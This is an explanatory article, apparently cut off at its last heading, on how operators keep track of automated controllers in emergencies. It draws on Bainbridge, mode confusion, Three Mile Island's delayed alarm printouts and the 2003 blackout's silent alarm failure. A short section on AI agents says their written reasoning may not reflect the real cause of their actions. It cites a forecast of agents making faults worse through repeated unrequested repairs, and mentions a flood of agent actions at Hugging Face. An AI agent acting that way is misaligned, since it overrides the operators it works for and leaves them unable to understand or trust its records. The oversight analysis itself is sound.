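# How operators understand an automated controller during an emergency: logs, telemetry and transparency

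## What operators need to know in an emergency, and where they look for it

Power stations, pipelines, aircraft and computer networks run under automatic control most of the time, with a few people supervising. When the automatic system goes wrong, or follows its rules in a situation its designers did not foresee, those people have to work out what is happening from screens, alarms and stored records, and then step in. Human factors, the study of how people work with machines, covers this problem. Much of what researchers know about it comes from airline cockpits and industrial control rooms. People have recently begun to supervise a new kind of machine, software agents built on AI models.

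In a hypothetical plant, a pump sends cooling water through a pipe to a furnace. A small computer reads the pressure in the pipe. When the pressure drops below a set limit, the computer stops the pump and shuts a valve, because low pressure usually means a burst pipe. This computer is the controller, meaning any automated system that chooses and carries out actions, from a valve circuit to an AI agent. The operator is the person responsible for supervising the controller and stepping in when it goes wrong. One night the pressure sensor breaks and reads zero. The controller shuts off the water even though the pipe is intact, and the furnace begins to overheat.

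In an emergency, the operator can look at telemetry, alarms and the controller's log. Telemetry is the continuous stream of measurements, such as pressure, flow and temperature, that reaches the screen every second. An alarm may be a horn or a red tile that lights up. The glossary of NIST, the American standards institute, defines it as any device or function that signals an abnormal condition with a sound or a visible change to attract attention. The log is a stored list of events and actions with the time of each, such as "pressure below limit at 02:14:07, pump stopped at 02:14:09, valve shut at 02:14:10". An event recorder also saves the raw signals, but like an airliner's flight recorder, it is for investigators, and nobody reads it during the shift.

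The operator needs to know what the controller is doing, why, and what it will do next. The first is easy here, since the log shows a stopped pump and a shut valve. The second is harder, because a pressure reading of zero is equally consistent with a burst pipe and a broken sensor. To tell which it is, the operator has to notice that water was still reaching the furnace at the normal rate when the pump stopped. The third is easy to get wrong. If the operator simply reopens the valve, the controller will shut it again, because the sensor still reads zero.

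The three questions come from pilots. Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, reported on three years with crews at two American airlines who flew the Boeing 757, then a heavily automated aircraft. The crews generally liked the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how the automation affected their workload and errors. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, extended a list of Wiener's into a set of questions pilots ask when they describe incidents. The set includes the three questions and "How did I get into this mode?"

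Woods and Sarter also found that crews usually discover a misunderstanding when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and seldom from the displays that are supposed to reveal it. By then there may be too little time to recover. On their evidence, the risk is greatest when a system acts without having just been given an instruction, its users don't fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and is about to do.

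### During the event and after it

Answering the three questions while there is still time to act is a different task from reconstruction, which means working out after the event what a system did, in what order and why. A record that serves one task well can be useless for the other.

If the event recorder in the invented plant stores a thousand readings a second, an investigator with three weeks to analyze them can show to the millisecond that the sensor failed before the pump stopped. The operator cannot use those readings while the furnace is overheating. The red tile can direct the operator to the right pipe within seconds, but no record of the alarm remains after a reset unless someone has set up the system to store it.

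Investigators also know, as the crew did not, how the accident ended and which of hundreds of readings mattered. Woods and Sarter describe reviewers who look back at an accident and ask how the crew could have missed the one critical piece of information when all the data were there. But a fact's presence in the log is poor evidence that anyone could have understood it at the time, and inquiries that assume otherwise tend to end by blaming the operator.

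Writing a record also does not guarantee that the writer understands it. Plants used to require operators to write the log by hand to keep them alert, but Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation* that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

### The time budget

How long the operator has is a matter of subtraction:

**time left to act = time until harm − (time to notice + time to understand + time to carry out the response)**

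Suppose, using invented numbers, that the furnace lining cracks 12 minutes after the water stops. The operator takes 3 minutes to acknowledge the alarm, 4 to work out that the sensor is at fault, and 3 to switch the controller to manual, open the valve and restart the pump. This takes 10 minutes in total, leaving 2 to spare. If the alarm arrives 3 minutes late, the lining cracks 1 minute before the operator can finish, even if the operator does everything right.

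The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the same calculation in its 2012 guidance on how reactor crews respond to fires. Its "time available" is the time until harm minus the delay before the crew acknowledges the cue, which is 9 minutes in the furnace example. Its "time required" is the time the crew needs to think and act, which is 7 minutes in that example. A response is feasible only if the time required is less than the time available. Otherwise, analysts must set the probability of failure at 1. They must do the same when the fire has knocked out every instrument that could prompt the action, because the crew would have no cue to act. The time required should also allow for slower crews. If the fastest operators can line up a valve in 15 to 20 minutes and every crew can do it within 35, the analyst should use 35.

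Real times vary, and a margin of two minutes may vanish with a slow crew or a hot furnace. A newer method that the NRC published in 2022 accounts for this variation by separating two ways an operator can fail. One is a mistake in detecting, diagnosing, deciding or acting, with probability P<sub>c</sub>. The other is running out of time, with probability P<sub>t</sub>, which analysts calculate from the spread of both the time available and the time required. The overall chance of failure is 1 − (1 − P<sub>c</sub>)(1 − P<sub>t</sub>). With invented values of 5% for a mistake and 20% for running out of time, the total is 1 − 0.95 × 0.80, or 24%, mostly from running out of time.

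The 12 minutes depend on the furnace and no display can change them, but displays, alarms and logs can shorten or lengthen the time people spend noticing and understanding what is happening. False readings add time because somebody has to work out that they are false. Alarms that arrive faster than anyone can read them also add time.

### Situation awareness and mode confusion

The operator is trying to achieve situation awareness, a standard term that the human factors researcher Mica Endsley formally defined in 1995. IEEE's overview, *Situational Awareness*, lists the definition's three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what is likely to happen to them. In the plant, the first level is seeing that the pressure reads zero and the valve is shut. The second is understanding that the sensor has broken, not the pipe. The third is foreseeing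 that the controller will shut the valve again and that the furnace will crack at about 02:26.

The levels roughly match the three questions, and they help show where an operator got stuck. An operator who never saw the alarm needs a louder one, but a louder alarm wouldn't help someone who saw it and thought a pipe had burst. A second pressure sensor might help in that case.

Mode confusion is a common way for operators to get stuck. A mode is a setting that changes what a controller does with the same input, and mode confusion is acting as though the controller were in one mode when it is in another. Suppose the pump controller has an automatic and a manual mode. In manual, the "open" button opens the valve and leaves it open. In automatic, the button opens the valve, but the controller shuts it again two seconds later. An operator who has not noticed that the controller is in automatic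 may press the button five times and conclude that the valve is broken, losing minutes of the limited time available to respond.

Sarter and Woods argue in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* that each mode added for flexibility gives the supervisor one more thing to know and track. Unlike early devices, which changed mode only on command, modern cockpit systems can also change mode by themselves, for instance on reaching a target altitude. In 1990, an Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore after entering a mode called "open descent", in which the engines go to idle and the aircraft holds its speed by descending. The pilot had selected a lower altitude, which triggers open descent only when the aircraft is already close to its previous target altitude. The crew discovered what had happened about ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover from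 idle.

### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in 1983 that these problems may grow as controllers improve and operators have to step in less often. Designers who think of people as unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the hardest cases, which the designers could not work out how to automate, and has less practice than before when they arise.

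Bainbridge described how lack of practice affects several kinds of skill. Manual control deteriorates with disuse, so a once expert operator who has spent years monitoring may overcorrect on taking over, and then be unable to tell whether the swings on the dial come from the fault or from the correction. Knowledge of how the plant behaves is harder to recall the less often a person uses it. Operators also need a running picture of the plant's current state, which takes time to build. Those who controlled plants by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator called by an alarm to a plant that has been running automatically doesn't have that time and must act on minimum information.

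Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments, going back to 1950, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. An automatic alarm system therefore has to monitor the process, and somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, no person can verify in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. A good controller may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so that nothing looks wrong until it can no longer compensate.

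The paper is a five-page argument with no experiment of its own, and Bainbridge did not conclude that plants should return to hand control. Bainbridge argued that the controller should shut the plant down automatically where doing so is simple and inexpensive. Where a failure develops within seconds, only an automatic response can work, and if engineers cannot make one reliable and failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. The argument applies to the cases in between, such as an aircraft in the air or a furnace that needs its water, where stopping is dangerous and a person has minutes to act. For those cases Bainbridge recommended regular hands-on practice or simulator training, and systems whose failures are obvious. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least experience on the job.

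The same worry now applies to computer services, where engineers take turns being on call for breakdowns. The software writer Boris Tane has proposed that AI agents respond first and page a person only for problems they cannot solve, with the evidence already assembled. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects this to work in many cases but worries about the rest. The agents may try to repair a fault they cannot handle, make it worse, and keep trying while people struggle to understand both the original fault and the agents' changes. Hochstein offers no example of this yet, but the forecast follows closely from Bainbridge's reasoning. The evidence assembled under Tane's proposal would help only if the agents had diagnosed the fault correctly.

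### AI agents and their records

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with software tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also defines agents as working "with little to no human oversight". A transcript is the full record of the inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and tool results in an agent's run. The chain of thought is the part of the transcript in which the model writes out reasoning before it acts or answers.

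A transcript seems to be a better record than the pump's log. The log gives only the action and the time, so the operator must infer the reason. The transcript contains text that looks like a reason, but that text may not give the real cause of the action.

Agents also leave supervisors less time to respond to a failure, even though supervisors need longer to understand what is happening. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) write that a supervisor needs a usable picture of the system's present state, its likely next actions and the limits of its competence, as well as the authority and time to intervene. When agents hand work to other agents, events move faster, so harm can follow a failure sooner. The agents' behaviour is also harder to predict, so it takes longer to understand. Studies cited in the paper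 found that people supervising software agents check selectively, using rules of thumb, because they cannot fully inspect fast and complicated behaviour as it happens. The paper takes these points from earlier research and leaves the measurement of supervision to later work.

### How records fail

The cases below involve very different machines, from a reactor to a swarm of AI agents, but the records failed people in just a few ways.

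- **Late.** The information is correct and arrives after the moment when it could have helped, as with the alarm printer at Three Mile Island in 1979.
- **Missing.** Nothing arrives at all. The worst form is silent failure, when a monitoring tool stops without telling anyone and a quiet screen looks like a healthy system. This happened in the North American blackout of 2003.
- **False.** The screen shows normal readings while the machine does something else. A broken sensor can cause this by accident, and attackers have done it to industrial plants on purpose.
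- **Unreadable.** The record exists, but nobody can open or interpret it, for instance because an attacker has encrypted it.
- **Held by others.** The people who need the record have to ask another organisation for it, a difficulty that arises with driverless cars and with AI agents that one company runs and another company encounters.
- **Too large.** Everything is there, in a quantity that no person can read in the time available. The thousands of actions by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July 2026 are the clearest example.

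Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had instruments in front of them, but nobody had told them about the automatic function that was moving the aircraft's nose.

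## Three Mile Island, 1979: alarms that printed too late

The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, melted part of a reactor's core on the morning of March 28, 1979. It began with a type of pump failure that the plant could normally handle. A valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The four men responsible for the control room did not know about the leak for more than two hours.

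In this type of reactor, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, connected to the reactor's cooling system, holds water with steam above it. No gauge showed how much water was in the reactor, so operators inferred it from the level in the pressurizer. A relief valve on top of the pressurizer opens automatically when pressure gets too high and should close when the pressure falls. If it sticks open, operators can shut the block valve, a second valve on the same line.

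### The first two and a half hours

The pumps feeding the steam generators stopped just after 4 a.m., and the turbine shut down. *Preliminary Sequence of Events* (Long, 1979), a chronology that the plant's owners had ready within three weeks, lists what happened next, timed from that moment. The relief valve opened at 3 seconds, and the reactor shut itself down at 8 seconds, although radioactive decay in the fuel kept producing heat. At 13 seconds the pressure had fallen far enough that the relief valve should have closed, but it stayed open.

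After two minutes, the falling pressure triggered high pressure injection, an emergency system that pours about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor. The operators overrode this correct response because they could see the pressurizer filling up, and their training had taught them never to let it fill completely, since pressure is hard to control without the steam cushion. Less than five minutes into the accident, they stopped one injection pump and cut the flow to under 100 gallons a minute. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission) concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the injection running.

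The pressurizer was filling because the leak was at its top. As pressure dropped, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam bubbles pushed water out of the reactor and up into the pressurizer. The operators relied on the pressurizer level, which was high while the reactor was emptying.

The operators also had other faults to deal with. Two closed valves were blocking the emergency water supply to the steam generators, and a maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that would have shown this. An operator found and opened the valves eight minutes into the accident. The delay made little difference to the outcome, but the problem distracted the operators. Trouble elsewhere in the steam system then occupied the shift supervisor and one of the two control room operators for most of the first hour.

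Meanwhile, signs of a leak accumulated. About 11 minutes into the accident, an alarm signalled high water in the sump, the pit under the reactor building that collects spilled water. At 15 minutes, a safety disc burst on the tank that received the relief valve's discharge. After an hour, the main coolant pumps were shaking because they were pumping steam along with water. Following their procedures, the operators shut down two of the pumps at 74 minutes and the other two at 101. That ended the forced flow of water through the core, and the top of the core was soon uncovered.

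Someone closed the block valve 2 hours 22 minutes into the accident. Witnesses disagreed about whose idea it was. One operator testified that the idea came from a supervisor arriving for the next shift, and that the crew had run out of other things to try. Pressure began to recover at once, but the damage continued because nobody restored full injection for almost another hour. Radiation alarms sounded at about 2 hours 45 minutes, and managers declared an emergency shortly before 7 a.m.

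### A light that showed the command

The relief valve opened when an electrical coil received power and was supposed to close when the power went off. A single red light on the panel came on and went out with the signal to the valve. At 13 seconds the controller cut the power and the light went out, but the valve stayed open. Operators could not tell this from the light, which showed only whether the signal was on.

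Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues examined the control room for the NRC's inquiry in *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance* (1980). They built a full-scale model of the room from photographs and had the shift crew walk through what they had done. They pointed out that an American military design standard forbade this kind of indicator. The standard did not allow an unlit lamp to signal that an action was complete, and it required a change on a display to reflect a change in the equipment, not only in the command.

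The crew could have caught the error in two other ways. One was the temperature of the pipe leading away from the valve, which an operator requested from the plant computer three times. According to Long's chronology, the computer printed 285°F at 25 minutes, 283°F at 80 minutes and 229°F at 138 minutes. One emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open relief valve, and another told operators to close the block valve at 130°F. But a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, and the pipe normally sat at about 198°F, so the crew was used to a reading at which the second procedure already required them to close the block valve. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered a figure of around 230°F and attributed it to heat left over from the valve's brief opening at the start.

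The first two printouts are hard to reconcile with that explanation, because a cooling pipe should lose more than about two degrees in 55 minutes. This is easy to notice when both readings appear together, but the crew got them almost an hour apart, while dealing with several other problems, and had no procedure giving the expected cooling rate.

Operators could also have checked the tank that caught the discharge. Its pressure and temperature would have shown that something was still flowing in, but the gauges were on a panel outside the main working area, and no chart showed whether the readings were rising or falling. Operators controlling the plant by hand would have had to leave their posts to read them.

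### The alarms and the printer

More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the crew could not silence the trivial ones. Malone and colleagues counted over 750 alarm tiles in the control room, neither grouped by function nor ranked by importance. Burns and Roe, the engineering firm that designed the room, recognized the danger of too many alarms while designing it but never resolved the problem. Craig Faust, one of the operators, later said, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel."

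This is an alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can read and act on them. Some of the gauges that might have helped the operators despite the flood went off scale. The pressurizer level rose above the top of its range shortly before six minutes into the accident and stayed there for about four minutes. At 2 hours 12 minutes, the temperature of the water leaving one side of the reactor passed 620°F, the top of a recorded range set for normal operation, although the sensor could measure up to about 650°F.

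The plant computer also printed a list of alarms. It monitored about 3,000 measurements and printed a line whenever one crossed an alarm limit or changed state, including a return to normal. Each line took 4.2 seconds to print, so the printer could produce about 14 a minute.

Suppose alarms arrive at a steady rate *a* and the printer prints them at a lower rate *p*. After *t* minutes, *at* alarms have arrived and *pt* have come out on paper, so (*a* − *p*)*t* are waiting. A new alarm has to wait for all of those to print, which takes:

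**delay = (*a* − *p*)*t* / *p* = (*a*/*p* − 1)*t***

With an assumed 20 alarms a minute, *a*/*p* is 1.4, and an alarm that arrives after an hour prints 24 minutes late. The delay grows as long as alarms keep arriving at that rate. If they stop after an hour, the printer needs another 24 minutes to catch up. Until then, an operator reading the newest printed line would see the state of the plant some time earlier.

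The Kemeny Commission found that the printer ran more than an hour and a half behind events and at one point jammed, losing information. Long lists the printer as out of service from 1:13:27 to 2:47:31 after the turbine shut down, a gap of 94 minutes. Neither account mentions that at 167 minutes, with about 93 minutes' worth of alarms waiting to print, the operators used a function that erased the waiting alarms and started again with new ones. No other copy of the list existed, so the alarms from about 74 to 167 minutes were lost. During that time the core was first uncovered and began to overheat.

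The length of the queue almost exactly matches the gap, so the erasure alone is enough to explain the lost record. The printer may well have jammed too, because at one point in the accident it was at least 161 minutes behind, and even a full queue of 1,365 alarms takes only about 96 minutes to print at normal speed.

If alarms came in evenly and the printer never stopped, a 94-minute delay for an alarm raised at 73 minutes means that *a*/*p* was roughly 2.3, with about 33 alarms coming in each minute. The queue would then have held around 1,345 alarms and been almost full. When it was full, the computer stored no new alarms until it had room, so some of the lost alarms may never have been in its memory. The program printed a notice when this happened, whereas the failure in the 2003 blackout was silent.

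It was reasonable for the crew to erase the queue. They needed to know the state of the plant at 6:48 a.m., and the printer was still printing alarms from 5:14. The computer had no way to skip to the newest alarms and keep the old ones, so to see what was happening, the crew had to destroy evidence that investigators would later want.

### How investigators filled the gap

The best surviving record came from a reactimeter, a data recorder that Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, had installed for start-up tests and never removed. The NRC did not require plants to have one. The reactimeter saved 24 channels of data to magnetic tape every 3 seconds, including the pressurizer level, coolant flow and several temperatures. Over the first two and a half hours, that comes to 3,000 sets of readings, or 72,000 values.

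Every three seconds, one channel recorded on tape the pressure in the tank that caught the relief valve's discharge. This pressure was evidence of the leak, but the operators' gauge for it was on an out-of-the-way panel.

The reactimeter's pressure channel for the reactor covered only 1,700 to 2,500 pounds per square inch (psi), and the pressure fell below that range within minutes. For this and other data the reactimeter missed, investigators turned to the control room's strip charts, on which pens drew continuous lines on moving paper. Many charts moved at only about an inch an hour. Some recorders printed many measurements on top of one another, and a few had paper jams that nobody cleared for hours. The charts showed trends well but were poor for exact times. The investigators also used the control room logs, the alarms that were printed, and interviews with the crew.

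Even so, they were far from knowing what had happened inside the reactor. The Kemeny Commission cited an estimate that zero to a few tons of fuel had liquefied by dissolving in the hot metal around it, and warned that nobody would know the damage for certain until someone examined the core. When engineers eventually did, they found that about a fifth of the core material had flowed out of place as a liquid. They dated the largest flow to between 224 and 226 minutes into the accident, because the neutron count, pressure and coolant temperature jumped together then. This reconstruction took at least a decade and needed cameras, metal samples and computer models as well as the recordings.

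### Operator error

In its overview, the Kemeny Commission partly blamed the operators, saying that mechanical faults started the accident and human errors made it much worse. But it also found that deficient training had left the operators unprepared, that several procedures were inadequate, and that nobody had systematically checked how the control room would work in a serious accident. It judged that with so many deficiencies, an accident like this one was bound to happen eventually.

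Malone and colleagues went further and attributed the errors to the design, procedures and training rather than to the operators themselves. They had some evidence for this. The shift supervisor had the highest score of all the plant's operators on the latest requalification exam, and the two control room operators were in the top half. Operators spent only 5% of their training time on a simulator, where they could practise diagnosing faults. The written procedure for a leak told them to expect low pressure and a low pressurizer level. During the accident, the operators had low pressure and a high level, a combination the procedure did not cover.

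A similar event at another plant is stronger evidence than the findings of a human factors firm, which might be expected to find human factors problems. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. The pressurizer level rose while pressure fell, and that crew also interfered with the injection. Derivan, who was the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse that day, draws on that experience in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. That two crews made the same mistake suggests a shared cause, such as their training, more than carelessness by a few individuals.

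The comparison only partly clears the Three Mile Island crew. Operators at Davis-Besse shut the block valve after about 20 minutes, compared with 142 at Three Mile Island. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at only 9% power, so its crew had much less heat to deal with. More than a year before the Three Mile Island accident, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power could well uncover the core. An NRC official and an engineer at another utility raised related concerns. Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC passed the lesson on to the plants.

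Malone and colleagues also visited two plants of the same age, Calvert Cliffs and Oconee, and found that their control rooms were less visually demanding, partly because they showed some alarms on video screens, so better designs were possible at the time. Nobody tested whether the Three Mile Island crew would have found the leak sooner in one of those rooms. Even there, they would still have needed to know that a pressurizer can be full while the reactor below it is emptying.

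### What changed in control rooms

The NRC's most direct remedy was to require control rooms to show the valve's actual position. It also made plants review their control rooms in detail and correct design faults. Terry, a vice president at the utility Niagara Mohawk, wrote in a letter on the requirement that its purpose was to help operators prevent or cope with accidents by giving them better information.

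In the early 1980s the NRC also required a safety parameter display, a screen or group of indicators that brings together the few measurements an operator needs to judge whether the plant is safe. It covers the nuclear reaction, the cooling of the core, the soundness of the cooling system, radioactivity and the state of the containment building. It is meant to let the crew check the plant's basic condition before they have worked out which part has failed.

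A display that combined temperature and pressure readings might have helped the operators recognize that water in the reactor was boiling. For much of the first hour, the pressure was about 1,015 psi and the average water temperature was about 550°F. Water at that pressure boils at roughly 548°F. Both readings were available, but nothing in the control room showed that together they meant boiling, and an operator would have had to look up the boiling point in a table. After the accident, the NRC required plants to install a meter that continuously compares the water's temperature with its boiling point. The simulator experiments described later address whether more information of this kind improves crews' performance in general.

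Rules on post-accident instruments addressed the gauges that ran off scale or failed by requiring plants to have key instruments with ranges wide enough for an accident, and sensors and cables that could survive the heat, moisture and radiation. But as late as 2013, NRC guidance was not based on a comprehensive study of which instruments a crew would need once fuel had started to melt.

Alarm floods were harder to fix, both in nuclear plants and in other industries. Before an explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes. British industry guidance followed in 1999, and ISA-18.2, an American standard for process industries such as refining and chemicals, followed in 2009. The standard defines a flood as more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes for one operator, and recommends that a control room spend less than 1% of its time in a flood.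 In normal operation, an operator should get about one alarm every 10 minutes.

The queue formula may explain why the limit is so low. An operator might need one minute to read an alarm, understand it and decide what to do. If 100 alarms then arrive evenly over 10 minutes, *a*/*p* is 10, and the last one waits 90 minutes before the operator reads it. Even a printer of unlimited speed would not have shortened that wait, because the unread alarms would have piled up on paper instead of in the computer's memory.

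The useful remedies therefore reduce the number of alarms that reach the operator. Designers can rank alarms, group them, or hide those that follow automatically from an event the crew already knows about, such as low steam pressure at a turbine that has just stopped. But hiding an alarm can also conceal a real fault. At Three Mile Island, the alarm for a hot pipe below the relief valve came 30 seconds into the accident, when the valve had just opened and the pipe was expected to be hot. A simple rule would have hidden that alarm, so a better rule would have restored it when the pipe failed to cool.

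Two decades after the accident, nuclear plants still far exceeded the later standard's limit. *Alarm Processing Methods* (2003), from EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, reported that hundreds of alarms often occurred in the first several minutes after a plant shut down suddenly. Even 200 alarms, spread over 10 minutes and shared between two operators, would be 10 times the limit. EPRI's *Advanced Control Room Alarm System* (2005) found that the conventional systems in most operating plants had little ability to filter out meaningless alarms, which could mask important ones. The NRC has used research on how alarm design affects operators to revise its guidance for reviewing alarm systems. EPRI's figures are more than 20 years old, so they don't show how well control rooms modernized since then handle a flood of alarms.

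## The 2003 North American blackout: alarm software that stopped without warning

On the afternoon of August 14, 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, stopped working. The operators received no alarms, and for almost an hour and a half they took this to mean that their part of the grid was fine. By 4:13 p.m., a failure that began on FirstEnergy's lines had cut off power to about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario.

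The American and Canadian governments set up a joint inquiry the next day. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) estimated the cost in the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion. NERC, the industry body that wrote the grid's then-voluntary reliability rules, ran the technical investigation.

The controllers in this case are protective relays, devices that disconnect a power line within a fraction of a second when they detect a short circuit. The power then takes other routes, so the remaining lines carry more. Operators use the energy management system to find out when a relay has acted. This group of computers collects and displays readings from the grid and raises alarms.

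### The afternoon of August 14

| Time | Grid and computers | FirstEnergy's staff |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stops | Nobody notices |
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line touches a tree, disconnects and reconnects | The operators get no alarm. AEP, the neighbouring utility, phones at 14:32 |
| 14:41 and 14:54 | The main server fails, then the backup | Automatic pages go to the computer staff, who do not tell the operators |
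| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line touches a tree and disconnects | The operators get no alarm |
| 15:08 | The main server is running again, with the alarm software still frozen | The computer staff believe they have fixed everything |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line touches a tree and disconnects | The operators get no alarm |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton disconnects for good | At 15:42 an operator tells the computer staff, "I think we've got something seriously sick" |
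| 15:45 | Smaller lines around Akron are failing | The operators accept that Star–South Canton is out |
| 16:05:57 | The overloaded Sammis–Star line disconnects | The cascade is now too fast for anyone to stop |
| 16:13 | More than 508 generating units have shut down | |

The first three major lines to fail were all within their emergency limits. Harding–Chamberlin was carrying only 44% of its limit when it touched an overgrown tree. By contrast, so much power had shifted onto Sammis–Star that its relay detected high current and low voltage, and disconnected the line as if there had been a short circuit.

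About 60 minutes passed between the loss of Harding–Chamberlin and the loss of Sammis–Star. For the first 36 minutes, the operators did not know that anything was wrong with their system, which left them 24 minutes to work out what had happened and respond.

### The software fault

FirstEnergy's alarm software was part of XA/21, a control-room system made by GE. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* reports, from interviews with the company, that engineers took about eight weeks to find the fault in roughly a million lines of code. The fault was a race condition, in which two programs could write to the same stored data at the same moment and the result depended on which wrote first.

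A simplified, invented example shows how this can freeze an alarm system. Suppose the computer stores pending alarms in a list, and each entry holds the number of the next alarm to handle. Alarm 1 points to alarm 2, which is marked as the last.

1. Program A copies alarm 1, including its link to alarm 2, in order to add some text.
2. Before A has finished, program B moves alarm 2 to the front because it is more urgent. Alarm 2 now leads to alarm 1, and B marks alarm 1 as the last.
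3. Program A writes its old copy of alarm 1 back into the list, with the old link to alarm 2.

Alarms 1 and 2 now lead to each other, so software working through the list will loop forever. The list would have been fine if either program had finished before the other began. The usual fix is a lock, which makes one program wait until the other is done.

At FirstEnergy, the clash corrupted the shared data and sent the alarm software into an endless loop. The two programs could clash only within a window of a few milliseconds, and GE said XA/21 had run for more than three million hours without this happening. Its engineers reproduced the fault only by adding delays to the code, which made a clash more likely. A GE manager doubted that more testing would have found it. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, replied that makers of critical systems were ignoring a large body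 of research on building reliable software. Both may be right, but a control room still has to plan for its alarm software to fail, and FirstEnergy's had already failed several times in other ways.

New readings piled up behind the stuck alarm until they overflowed, and the main server failed. The backup server automatically took over its programs, including the alarm software in its frozen state, so the alarms did not return, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. When the computer staff restarted the main server at 15:08, diagnostics showed that every program was running, including the alarm software, which was stuck in a loop. Nobody asked the operators whether they were getting alarms.

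Staff discussed a "cold" restart of the whole system after 15:42 but decided against it, because the operators would have lost their remaining displays for an unknown time while the grid was precarious. They did the restart early the next morning, and it fixed the problem.

### Why a quiet screen looked like a healthy grid

An alarm screen shows only what has gone wrong, so an empty screen can mean either that nothing has gone wrong or that the alarm software has stopped. This ambiguity makes a silent failure worse than an obvious one. NERC's *Technical Analysis of the August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) concluded that the operators would have been only partly handicapped if they had known the alarms were off.

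They would have managed because the rest of the system was still collecting correct readings. An operator who opened the right display shortly after 15:05 could have seen that Harding–Chamberlin was out, but there were many displays and nobody had a reason to search them. The control room also had no map board, a wall diagram of the grid that can show at a glance which lines are out. While both servers were down, a screen could take 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three. The paper charts on the wall kept moving with their pens stuck at the last valid reading, so they drew flat lines that made the grid look very steady.

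The lack of alarms was itself a clue that the software had failed. NERC noted that scores of routine alarms would normally have printed in the roughly 90 minutes that the operators received none. If 40 is a typical number for 90 minutes, and alarms arrive independently, the chance of getting none for *t* minutes is e<sup>−40*t*/90</sup>. That is about 1% for 10 minutes and about 1 in 7,000 for 20. A computer could have flagged the gap by 14:34. People are much worse than computers at noticing that something hasn't happened, especially when they are busy, so NERC was somewhat harsh in calling the operators "complicit" for missing it.

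The operators' dismissal of AEP's telephone calls is harder to excuse. AEP owned the other end of the Star–South Canton line and had seen it disconnect at 14:27. When AEP phoned, FirstEnergy's operators replied that they had seen nothing. They discussed the call among themselves at 14:51, with some concern, and then dropped the matter. AEP phoned again at 15:19, after its own equipment had confirmed the event, and an operator repeated that with no alarms there was no problem. A minute later AEP, misled by the silent alarm failure at FirstEnergy, decided to treat its own correct data as a "fluke".

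From 15:35 the calls came faster. Power plants reported voltage spikes, and staff at the Perry nuclear plant called three times, finally warning that it was close to shutting down. The operators began to believe that something was wrong, but thought it was "somebody else's problem". A tree-trimming crew saw a line touch a tree but reported the wrong line, one that the operators could see was carrying power. The Task Force blamed the delay mostly on operators not sharing what they heard. They sat in separate rooms, kept separate handwritten logs and had no set procedure for briefing the next shift. Each report was easy to dismiss by itself, and no operator had heard all of them.

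### A regular "still alive" signal

FirstEnergy had no periodic check on its alarm software. The standard remedy is a heartbeat, a short "still alive" message that the monitoring tool sends at fixed intervals. A separate device sounds an alarm if a message fails to arrive on time.

A heartbeat message confirming only that the alarm software was running could have continued all afternoon without revealing this fault, just as the diagnostics at 15:08 found nothing wrong. It is safer to send a test alarm along the same path as the real ones and check that it reaches the operator's screen. The checking device should be on a separate computer, so that the same fault cannot stop both it and the alarm software. It should also warn the operators directly, since FirstEnergy's automatic pages reached only the computer staff. Because the checking device can fail too, a clock on the operators' display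 that moves forward only after a successful test would let them see that the checks are still happening.

The interval sets a limit on how long a failure can go unnoticed. If the tool sends a signal every *T* minutes, and the checker sounds an alarm after *k* signals in a row fail to arrive, plus a short delay *d*, then:

**longest time unaware = *kT* + *d***

If the signal comes every minute and the checker waits for two misses plus a 10-second delay, the alarm sounds at most 2 minutes 10 seconds after the tool stops. The longest wait occurs when the tool stops just after sending a signal. FirstEnergy's operators would have known by about 14:17, about 48 minutes before they lost Harding–Chamberlin. Even a signal every 15 minutes would have warned them by about 14:45.

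Waiting for two missed messages in a row reduces false alarms. If a healthy network loses one message in 1,000, a checker that reacts to a single miss will sound about 1.4 false alarms a day, and operators will soon ignore it. A checker that waits for two will sound about one every two years. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that messages are lost independently, while a network fault usually loses several together.

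### Other causes of the blackout

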